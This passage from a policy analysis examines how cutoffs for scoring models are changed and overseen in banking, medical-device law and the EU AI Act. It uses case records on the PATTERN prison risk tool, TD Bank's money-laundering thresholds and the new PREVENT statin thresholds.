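Banks have also worried that detailed rules discourage better models. In 2021, the law firm SRZ described concerns that applying the 2011 guidance mechanically could inhibit the use of machine learning to detect money laundering. Requiring validation before every change would also have prevented banks from adapting their fraud controls within days in March 2020. But the 2011 guidance required advance validation only for redeveloped models and material changes in structure or technique. Other adjustments needed an independent review, which can be quick. The complaint is therefore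 partly about how banks and examiners applied the guidance, and clarifying it might have been enough.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. Her objection concerns supervision in general, but it applies well to cutoffs. A bad cutoff rarely makes a bank unsafe, and is more likely to turn away genuine customers or let through moderate amounts of fraud for months. An examiner could once have raised such a problem early, as a departure from the guidance.

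Others think the guidance leaves banks with more obligations than it seems to. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks of the systems the guidance leaves out. Larson, in *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, made a related point about the 2021 statement. Its advice on testing thresholds was not binding, but the law requires banks to have monitoring systems, so a bank that ignored the advice could still get into trouble.

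Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Regulators gave them more in 2026. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for reviewing banks' use of advanced AI, including in fraud detection and credit decisions. It covers performance monitoring, documentation and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the framework is a resource for examiners and does not create new expectations for banks. An examiner can therefore ask who moved a cutoff, but the framework itself does not require the bank to have kept a record.

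More detailed expectations don't guarantee better monitoring either. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, two years after the British principles took effect, only around half of 105 financial firms reported ongoing monitoring. The principles didn't apply to many of those firms, so the figure doesn't show that the principles failed. Nobody seems to have counted the bad changes that the 2011 guidance prevented or the good ones it delayed.

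The case for flexibility is convincing for full validations, which are slow and expensive. It is much weaker for keeping a record of each change. A record may take an hour to write, and without it nobody can reliably reverse the change or learn from it. The withdrawn 2021 statement came close to a reasonable compromise by letting banks decide which smaller changes could skip revalidation. A bank that adopts such a policy should judge the size of a change by its effect on flags and misses, because a small move of the cutoff can nearly triple the false flags, as in the worked example at 8% prevalence.

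## Medical-device rules and the EU AI Act

Bank supervisors leave model approval to each bank, but medical-device regulators review a product before anyone may sell it, so changing the cutoff later can require a new review. In both the United States and the European Union, this depends mostly on who changes the cutoff and whether the original approval allowed for the change.

### When a new cutoff needs FDA review

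The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices in the United States, including software. Many devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A manufacturer that later changes such a device must file again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change in intended use. Devices on the stricter premarket approval route generally need a new filing for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the manufacturer mainly has to keep its own records.

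Neither test mentions cutoffs. But a manufacturer that raised the default cutoff enough to lower sensitivity from 80% to 60%, as in the earlier retuning example, could hardly argue that the change didn't significantly affect the device's effectiveness. A change that lowered sensitivity by half a percentage point might not need a filing, but neither test defines how large a drop would require one.

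Both tests apply only to changes in the product itself. In Scotland, an update to the mammography machines roughly tripled the recall rate of the Mia software, although its vendor had changed nothing. Under the American tests, such a jump in recalls would not require a vendor to file, but the vendor might have to file before changing the cutoff to correct it.

### What a predetermined change control plan contains

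Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers get future changes to a device approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Kelly and colleagues call for such plans in breast screening.

The agency explained what it expects in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission. In the 2024 text, the three parts are:

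- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, how often it expects to make it, and whether software or people will carry it out. If only some hospitals will get the change, the manufacturer describes the local conditions that justify it.
- **Modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model if necessary, test the result and release it. It includes the criteria that the changed device has to meet.
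- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the change. These data should represent the patients the device is for, and should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer compares the changed device with both the latest version and the original. Comparing it only with the latest version could let through ten updates that each lower sensitivity by one percentage point, for a total loss of ten points.

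If a change fails its test for reasons related to the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. If it passes, the manufacturer documents it, updates the labelling and informs users as the plan provides. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan generally breaks the law. The FDA can then seize the product or go to court. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

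The agency also recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and how users will learn of updates. A hospital could therefore check before buying whether the vendor may move the cutoff, though manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

### Whether retuning would fit such a plan

The guidance describes six hypothetical products, and none of the planned changes consists only of moving a cutoff. The closest example is an intensive-care alarm that detects when a patient is becoming unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

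A higher cutoff could pass the same test, but the benefit would be small because changing the cutoff can't improve the model's ranking. The FDA's example leaves the margin blank. If the margin were 3 percentage points, sensitivity in the worked example could fall from 80% to 77%, which would lower the false-positive rate only from 5% to about 4%.

Proving that the loss is within the margin also takes many cases. Suppose the new cutoff actually lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points and removes about a tenth of the false alarms. The manufacturer would need roughly 850 true cases for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 3 points. At a prevalence of 2%, that means following more than 40,000 patients. In normal times, a large vendor could do this with data from many hospitals, but it could hardly do so in the first weeks of an epidemic.

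Another example is a product that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition to improve its performance at specific sites. Only those sites get the update, and the new labelling explains how the model accounts for local experience and prevalence. The FDA therefore accepts in principle that a product can behave differently in different hospitals, which a plan for local cutoffs would also require.

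In a variation on this example, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it needs a new submission. Similarly, if a sepsis vendor's plan defined sepsis by billing codes, as Epic's first model did, the vendor could not rely on the plan for a new cutoff tested against the Sepsis-3 definition.

Plans can also cover new equipment. In one example, software that checks the position of feeding tubes becomes available for additional X-ray machines after the manufacturer shows it performs equally well on them. A mammography vendor could propose a similar plan, with a separately tested cutoff for each new machine or version of its software. The United Kingdom alone has 36 combinations of machine and software, so the plan would have to describe a method for setting cutoffs instead of listing them all.

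The agency will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. For a self-adjusting cutoff, the limits could be a minimum and a maximum. The agency also lists questions for manufacturers to consider, such as whether drift will trigger retraining, whether users can decline an update, and when to restore an earlier version. These are useful questions for a hospital to ask a vendor, but the guidance does not require every plan to let users decline updates.

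### Settings that users may adjust

Change control plans are for manufacturers. If the FDA has authorised a device with an adjustable threshold, a user who changes the threshold within the permitted range is using the device, not modifying it.

Avenda Health's prostate cancer planning software works this way, according to a product summary on the website of the consultancy Innolitics. The software combines magnetic resonance images with biopsy and other clinical data to estimate the probability of significant cancer at each point in the prostate. The doctor then selects a threshold, which requires no new FDA decision, and the software uses it to draw the boundary of the tumour. A lower threshold gives a larger boundary, which is less likely to leave out cancer but takes in more healthy tissue.

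A manufacturer that offers an adjustable cutoff has to show that the device is safe and effective across the whole range of cutoffs, not just at one. It might therefore prefer a fixed cutoff, even if its customers' base rates differ widely.

The law is less clear if the software lets a hospital change a cutoff that the labelling treats as fixed. The guidance on change control plans doesn't resolve this. US law generally leaves doctors free to use a marketed device on a patient as they judge best, but that principle fits poorly when a hospital's IT staff change the default for every patient. The hospital might argue that it is only using the product differently, while the FDA could regard the result as a modified device.

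### Hospital software outside device review

Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Software can qualify only if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Excluded software doesn't need FDA approval, and neither do changes to its cutoff. Internal governance, contracts and other laws still apply.

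Alerts are a difficult case for this exclusion. In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA treated sepsis alarms as devices, partly because clinicians have little time to check them before acting. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026. Epic's first sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review, so in practice the hospitals' own committees had to decide what to do with its cutoff.

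Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for clinical AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for the article supported the idea.

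A separate framework makes sense for cutoffs. A centre that builds its own model knows what the score means and what harm its errors cause, so it has less need for outside review of each adjustment. It still needs someone other than the developers to check the results. The same freedom would be harder to justify for a small hospital with a purchased model, which often can't measure sensitivity or find out what an update changed.

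### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

Change control plans don't help if nobody notices that a change is needed. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how people monitor AI devices in practice, including what triggers a closer evaluation and how organisations respond when performance declines. It wrote that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It listed changes in patients, clinical practice and input data as possible causes of worse performance.

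Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The agency had stressed that the request did not propose a policy change, and a year later there was still no specific federal rule on when to recheck a cutoff. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper that again invites comments on monitoring after sale, this time for devices that use generative AI.

The agency does plan to finalise its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, which it issued in draft in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

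The FDA has also hired ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract in November (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026), and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. Schabacker said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI has also begun accepting reports of AI problems through its existing network for medical devices.

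Incident reports rarely reveal missed cases, so the new framework could help more if it collects scores and outcomes from many hospitals. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a product, who has the authority to intervene. According to Health Data Management, a hospital needs someone who can override the device immediately, someone who can suspend it across a unit and someone who can decide when it is safe to use again.

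### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the provider, normally the vendor, and the deployer, such as a hospital. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product (a "conformity assessment"), as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
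|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | provider | build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring |
| Article 72 | provider | actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, under a written plan |
| Article 26 | deployer | follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
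| Article 43(4) | provider | obtain a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
| Article 25 | deployer that makes a substantial modification | take over the provider's duties |

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act thus ensures that someone can stop the system, but it doesn't specify who in a hospital may recalibrate it.

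These duties do not ensure that the provider gets all the data it needs for monitoring. Article 72 allows the provider to use data from deployers, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", but neither clearly obliges a hospital to share patients' outcomes. The provider and hospital would have to agree on that by contract, within data protection law.

Six months of logs may also be too little, because a breast screening service can wait up to three years to learn which cancers the software missed, and it may have deleted the scores by then. For medical devices, Article 12 doesn't list exactly what the logs must contain, so they may record every alert but leave out the cutoff in force and the scores of patients who had no alert. A hospital needs both to compare cutoffs.

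### When a new cutoff is a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes its intended purpose.

Moving a cutoff doesn't normally change the system's purpose, because a sepsis alert with a higher cutoff is still a sepsis alert. But a new cutoff could affect compliance, since Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and the provider has to state that level in the instructions. If the instructions give a sensitivity of 80% and a new cutoff lowers it to 60%, the system no longer performs as assessed. If the provider had tested a range of cutoffs and stated the accuracy at each, a move within that range would not be a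 substantial change, because it was foreseen.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. The exemption resembles an American change control plan, but it refers only to systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market. A fixed model whose vendor occasionally moves the cutoff does not learn in the usual sense.

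A strict reader could conclude that such a vendor can't use the exemption. But the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes any foreseen or planned change, and it doesn't mention learning. Relying on that definition seems better, because it would be odd for the rules to be stricter about a vendor changing a single number than about a model that updates itself. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the point.

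Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider. The hospital would then need a conformity assessment, technical documentation and its own monitoring plan. Few hospitals could manage this, so a cautious one may leave a bad cutoff in place. Device law already creates a similar risk, because anyone who modifies a medical device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

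### Dates and coverage

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a vendor may also have to consider whether a new cutoff counts as a significant design change.

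In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the EU AI Act that leaves most of these matters to device law. If the proposal became law, much of the analysis for hospitals would depend on how device rules incorporated the Act's requirements.

The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it expressly leaves systems that detect financial fraud out of that category. A European bank that raises its fraud cutoff will therefore not normally need a new assessment under the Act. Banks can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

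### A hospital in an epidemic

Suppose an epidemic fills a hospital with feverish patients, and the sepsis alert it bought produces more flags than the nurses can respond to. The hospital wants to raise the alert's cutoff for two months, although it expects sensitivity to fall from 80% to 60%. Suppose also that the alert is a medical device under US law and a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and that the Act's postponed duties already apply.

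| Action | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital moves the cutoff within the range in the instructions | no new submission | no new assessment; the hospital keeps monitoring and logging |
| Hospital moves it outside that range | unclear | breaches the instructions and may make the hospital the provider |
| Vendor moves it under a plan approved in advance | no new submission if the change passes its tests | probably no new assessment, but unclear for models that don't learn |
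| Vendor moves it without such a plan | new submission if the effect could be significant | new assessment if the change affects compliance |
| Hospital pauses the alerts | no approval needed | no approval needed; may be compulsory if use presents a risk |

If the vendor had no plan, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% would probably be large enough to require a new submission or assessment. The EU definition of a substantial modification doesn't distinguish a two-month change from a permanent one. It is also unclear how to measure the effect, because the stated 80% comes from patients before the epidemic and the alert may already be performing worse at the old cutoff. The hospital could argue that the epidemic caused the loss of accuracy and that the new cutoff limits the harm, but it would need outcome data to prove this.

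A plan written before the epidemic would help only if it allowed the right kind of change. A plan that permits a higher cutoff whenever flags increase would do harm if sepsis had really become more common, because the cutoff should then go down. The plan could instead tie the cutoff to the share of true cases among patients who score just above it, as the Manila tuberculosis programme did, but the hospital would have to wait to learn which of those patients had sepsis.

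In both systems, pausing the alerts is legally the easiest choice, even when raising the cutoff would do less harm. Vendors can avoid this problem by offering an adjustable range of cutoffs from the start, with the expected sensitivity and false-positive rate at each setting. The regulator would review the range once, and the hospital could then change the cutoff within that range as soon as it needed to.

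## Case records: cutoffs that were changed or left alone

Bank and medical-device rules set out who should approve a change to a cutoff, but institutions may not follow them. Public records document decisions about cutoffs in three American cases. The Justice Department moved the cutoffs of its prison risk score, TD Bank left its money-laundering thresholds almost untouched for years, and heart specialists had to choose new treatment cutoffs after a new risk score gave much lower numbers.

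### New cutoffs for federal prisoners

Under the First Step Act of 2018, US federal prisoners earn time credits for completing approved programmes. Those rated minimum or low risk for reoffending can use the credits to move early to prerelease custody or supervised release, unless their crime excludes them. The rating comes from PATTERN, a scoring tool with separate versions for men and women. It gives each prisoner one score for the risk of any return to custody or new arrest within three years of release, and another for the risk of a new arrest for violence. Cutoffs divide each score into minimum, low, medium and high risk, and the prisoner's overall level is the higher of the two.

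The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) describes how the tool changed. The department finalised version 1.2 in January 2020. By January 2021, outside consultants had found coding and scoring errors in it, and by June the Bureau of Prisons had fully adopted a corrected version, 1.2-R. But 1.2-R kept the old weights, which were based on faulty data. The consultants therefore calculated new weights for version 1.3 in the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). A prisoner could have had three different scores in less than two and a half years without doing anything differently.

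The department reconsidered the cutoffs when it adopted version 1.3. It wanted to let more prisoners benefit from the credits and to reduce racial disparities in the risk levels, while still protecting public safety. It did not claim that prisoners had become less likely to reoffend. The Attorney General directed the department to change the cutoffs for general reoffending and leave those for violence alone. The new cutoffs were due to take effect on 7 May 2022.

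To estimate the effect, the department applied the old and new cutoffs to version 1.3 scores for people released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. The table shows the share of men rated as minimum or low general risk.

| Men | Old cutoffs | New cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
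| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

Among women, the share rose from 78.3% to 83.2%. These figures cover only the general score, so fewer people would qualify. A man needs a low enough level on both the general and violence scores, and only 57.6% of men had a minimum or low risk of violence.

The new cutoffs reduced racial disparity by two measures and increased it by a third. White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in the lower-risk groups. The department reports that this ratio fell to 1.42, but the ratio calculated from its percentages is 1.51. The gap in percentage points shrank only from 24.0 to 22.1. In the medium and high groups, the disparity grew. Black men had been 1.54 times as likely as white men to be in those groups, and this rose to 1.64 times under the new cutoffs.

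The report also leaves out the reoffending rate among the men who moved into lower-risk groups, which is the most useful number for judging the change. The published reoffending rates were 32.7% in the new low group and 62.9% in the medium group. If risk rises steadily with the score, the rate among the men who moved must lie between these two figures. Of every 10,000 men, 1,120 would move to a lower-risk group, and between about 370 and 700 of them would reoffend within three years. The department presumably had the exact number, because it had the outcomes for both years.

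It reported instead that 28.1% of all men in the new lower-risk groups had reoffended. That average understates the risk at the cutoff because it includes many men with very low scores. In the worked example of 100,000 cases, precision overstates the risk at the cutoff in a similar way.

A new cutoff also can't correct a score that corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. The consultants found that, at the same general score, Native American men's reoffending rate was 14 to 15 percentage points higher than white men's, while Black men's was slightly lower. The department acknowledged that its new cutoffs would not directly correct these differences and promised to keep studying the tool.

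The annual report gives the new score ranges for general reoffending but not the old ones. Anyone who wants to reverse the change has to find the old ranges elsewhere, for example in an appendix to the Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, which lists the corrected ranges for version 1.2. The current ranges are easier to find, in the Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*.

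The law requires a public review every year, and National Institute of Justice consultants later produced the fourth. The department also held sessions for outside comments, including criticism, in September 2022, when the new cutoffs should have been in use for more than four months. It published the comments in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review*.

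The ACLU's *PATTERN Public Comment* objects to errors in the tool, its inputs, its scoring and its definition of reoffending. The definition matters for the cutoffs because it determines the base rate. Nearly half of the men in the department's data reoffended under the tool's broad definition, which counts arrests that may never lead to a conviction. The same cutoff would correspond to a lower risk under a narrower definition.

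### Thresholds left alone at TD Bank

TD Bank's software used about 40 rules, called scenarios, to detect possible money laundering. A rule might raise an alert when a customer received more than a certain amount within five days. The threshold was a dollar amount rather than a model's score, but it worked like a score cutoff because analysts looked only at activity that exceeded it.

In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty and admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, including that from at least 2014 to late 2022 it added no new rules and made no substantive changes to the thresholds of existing ones. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, dates a dozen new rules to between 2013 and 2015 in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), so the two accounts don't fully agree about the start of this period. The bank neither admitted nor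 denied FinCEN's additional findings.

In April 2017, the bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. In August 2020, it added Zelle payments to two existing rules for wire transfers, which flagged more than $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out over five days. But the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to use 90% of the 30-day limit within five days to reach even the lower threshold. According to FinCEN, the average Zelle payment at the bank was about $250, so reaching that threshold would have taken about 36 average payments. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules.

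The bank could therefore tell its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle, although the thresholds made an alert almost impossible. A list of rules without their thresholds would not have revealed the problem.

Many people noticed that the system was out of date. In 2013, the bank's federal supervisor, the OCC, told it to develop procedures for adapting its monitoring to market changes. In 2020, internal auditors found that the bank still had no procedure for introducing new rules. Outside consultants criticised the system in 2018, 2019 and 2021. Employees proposed new rules for Zelle and for domestic electronic transfers, but managers rejected or postponed them.

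Cost was a major reason. Executives expected the compliance budget to stay flat, and more alerts would have required more analysts. When staff reviewed the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false positives. According to FinCEN, adding every high-risk country to the rules for cash machines would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%. The bank was in effect limiting its flag rate while its customers' activity and risks grew.

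The bank also largely stopped threshold testing, which means examining activity just below a threshold to see how much of it the bank should have reported. From 2018 to 2022, it tested only one of its rules this way. During that period, a senior compliance officer assured an oversight committee that staff tested every rule.

Split authority made it easy to do nothing. The officer responsible for US compliance did not control the team that ran the monitoring software, and she considered technology outside her supervision. That team reported to the global head of anti-money-laundering work. FinCEN found that she relied on a subordinate to approve rule changes and generally did not review the approvals. Employees could propose changes and several managers could block them, but nobody was clearly responsible for making sure the rules still worked.

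The bank had no usable record of some decisions. When a regulator asked why the bank didn't monitor domestic electronic transfers, the bank could not find any earlier analysis to justify leaving them out. Other decisions were recorded without an end date. In 2011, managers paused rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to test and recalibrate the thresholds, but the rules stayed off until late 2022. FinCEN calculated that one paused rule would have generated more than 150 alerts for one group of customers alone.

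Three criminal networks moved over $670 million through the bank's accounts. Better thresholds would not have stopped all of it, because some employees helped the criminals and the monitoring system covered only 8% of transactions by number from January 2018 to April 2024.

According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), the bank agreed to a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452 million and a civil penalty of $1.3 billion. The OCC and the Federal Reserve imposed smaller penalties, which were credited against these amounts. FinCEN also required a search for suspicious transactions the bank had failed to report, and an independent review of which employees had been involved or had failed to pass on warnings. A proper record of each decision would have made much of the employee review unnecessary.

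### A new heart-risk score and its treatment cutoffs

In the United States, doctors decide whether to offer statins partly from a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The calculator behind the 7.5% treatment threshold overestimated this risk. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* puts the overestimate at 40% to 80% for present-day patients. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced new equations, called PREVENT, based on data from more than three million adults.

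*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median ten-year risk in a national sample was 6.0% with the old equations and 2.5% for the same people with the new ones, PREVENT. If the threshold had stayed at 7.5%, many people would therefore have lost their recommendation for treatment, although their health had not changed.

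Earlier studies estimated that 14 to 17 million adults would lose their statin recommendation. *A Critical Appraisal of Lipid Management in the Post-Statin Era* cites modelling in which this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or about one for every 140 people who lost the recommendation. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* looked at 36,430 primary care patients in the Vanderbilt system who were not taking statins, and found that switching to PREVENT reduced the number eligible by 78.2%.

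The official thresholds did not change until March 2026, when the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association replaced the 2018 guideline (ACC, 2026). For more than two years before that, a clinic could have installed the new equations and kept the old cutoff, making the same mistake as a tuberculosis programme that kept its cutoff of 40 after a software update.

*Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, summarises the guideline's new thresholds. The guideline recommends drug treatment from a ten-year PREVENT risk of 5%, down from 7.5% with the old equations. Treatment is reasonable from 3% after a discussion between doctor and patient. It is also reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3%, if their LDL ("bad") cholesterol is 160 to 189 or their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

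Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) gives the reasons for the lower thresholds. PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, and about as many adults have a PREVENT risk of at least 3% as had a risk of at least 5% under the old estimates. Trials also found that statins do more good than harm at ten-year risks of 3% or higher. The similar counts support lowering the threshold to keep the flag rate constant, while the trial evidence is about harms and would hold however many people had a risk above 3%.

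If the old equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, the committee's new thresholds of 5% and 3% are mostly the old cutoffs of 7.5% and 5% adjusted for the new score. With that much overestimation, a stated risk of 7.5% was really between 4.2% and 5.4%, and a stated 5% was really between 2.8% and 3.6%. The new thresholds fall within these ranges. The implied ratio of benefit to harm rose from about 12 at the 7.5% threshold to 19 at 5%, but this need not mean the committee changed its judgement about harms. The adjustment is correct only on average, because the old equations were not equally wrong for everyone.

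Diao and colleagues separated the effect of the new equations from that of the new thresholds. They counted adults aged 30 to 79 who were already taking statins or were recommended to take them.

| Change from the 2018 guideline | Effect on the number of adults |
|---|---|
| New equations, threshold still 7.5% | −10.4 million |
| Threshold lowered from 7.5% to 5% | +7.4 million |
| Both together | −3.0 million |
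| Both guidelines, including people for whom treatment is only "reasonable" | +20.8 million |

The large increase in the last row comes mainly from the new 30-year criterion. This criterion is a new policy rather than a translation of an old cutoff, because it offers treatment to middle-aged people whose ten-year risk would not have qualified them before. Readers could not see this difference from the total alone.

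Other studies also found large increases. ACC's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026) reports an estimate by Anderson and colleagues that 21.5 million people without known cardiovascular disease were newly eligible. ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) gives the latest estimate, nearly 25 million. The studies agree fairly well, but they all use the same national health survey, so an error in the survey would affect all of them.

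The changes also differed by sex and race. At the 5% threshold, the number of men with a recommendation or prescription fell by 3.5 million, while the number of women rose by 0.6 million. The share of Black adults with a recommendation or prescription fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points overall. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because PREVENT leaves out race, while the old equations gave Black adults a higher starting risk. They warn that gaps in treatment could widen, since Black adults are already less likely to get recommended statins and more likely to die of cardiovascular disease.

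### What a change record should contain

These cases show why a record needs to include more than the new cutoff. The table compares what the public can find out about each decision. For the heart thresholds, it uses Khan and Eaton's short summary because a busy doctor is more likely to read that than the full guideline.

| Item | Prison cutoffs | TD Bank's thresholds | Heart thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
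| Old cutoff | in a separate report | known for some rules | missing |
| New cutoff | yes | none for most rules | yes |
| Date | planned start | pauses had no end date | yes |
| Trigger or reason | yes | often cost, sometimes missing | yes |
| Data used | yes | threshold tests for one rule | only references to the guideline |
| Expected flags | yes, by sex and race | for some proposals | missing |
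| Expected errors | partly | missing | missing |
| Approver | Attorney General | unclear | the two heart associations |
| Dissent | published separately | in emails and chats | missing |
| Review date | yearly, by law | many reviews overdue | missing |
| Version behind each decision | plan to rescore everyone with 1.3 | not reported | thresholds name PREVENT |

The prison record is the most complete, although it lacks the reoffending rate among the men whose risk level changed. The TD Bank column relies on what investigators later reconstructed, so the bank's own files may contain more. Even so, the existing requirement that banks control and document changes did not produce a record that could explain TD Bank's decisions.

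The expected errors are the hardest item to fill in and easy to compare with the wrong baseline. In the worked example, misses rise from 400 to about 620 when prevalence reaches 8%, even with the cutoff lowered to hold the risk level constant. A reviewer might conclude that the new cutoff had failed, although the old one would have missed 1,600 cases. The record should therefore give the expected flags, misses and false flags for both cutoffs under the new conditions. The Justice Department compared flags this way, applying the old and new cutoffs to the same people and the same version of the score.

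If the score and cutoff change together, the record should also give the separate effect of each, as Diao and colleagues did. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether fewer people were flagged because of the new model or because of a decision to treat fewer people.

The record of each decision needs to include the version of the score and the cutoff in force at the time. A note that a prisoner was "medium risk" in 2021 is hard to check without knowing whether the score came from version 1.2 or 1.2-R. A ten-year risk of 6% in a patient's chart is just as ambiguous, because it is above the treatment threshold used with PREVENT but below the 7.5% threshold used with the old equations. The logs that the EU AI Act requires would help only if they included these details.

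Dissent belongs in the record because it shows what the approver knew. At TD Bank, employees' warnings were in private messages and rejected proposals, where a new manager was unlikely to find them. A few lines on who objected and why the approver went ahead would be enough. They would also protect an approver who had good reasons for a change that later turned out badly.

Decisions to change nothing also need a log entry. TD Bank's most harmful choices included rejected proposals and pauses that nobody ended, and a log of changes alone would have missed the rejections. An institution could record every formal proposal to move a cutoff, including those it rejects, and give pauses an expiry date, as with provisional cutoffs.

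### How common silent changes are

Three selected cases can't show how often a cutoff's errors change without anyone noticing. Each case is public for an unusual reason. A law requires the Justice Department to report on PATTERN, criminal investigators examined TD Bank, and medical associations publish their guidelines so that doctors can follow them. A hospital that forgets to adjust its sepsis alert, or a small bank that raises its fraud cutoff without announcing it, usually leaves no public record.

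These three cases could make typical practice look worse or better than it is. TD Bank is probably much worse than a typical bank, because ordinary lapses don't lead to billion-dollar penalties. The prison tool is probably documented far better than most scores. None of the three is a clean example of a change in the base rate, because the main changes were new versions of a score, new products and new policies.

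Some likely cases are less well documented. Koepke and Robinson (2018) used the term "zombie predictions" for the output of pretrial risk tools trained on data from before bail reform. If a reform makes missed court dates less common, a tool trained on older cases will overstate the risk, and judges who rely on it may detain people unnecessarily. The argument is plausible, but to confirm it for a particular court, researchers would need scores, cutoffs and outcomes from before and after the reform. They would also have to account for detained defendants, who cannot miss a court date.

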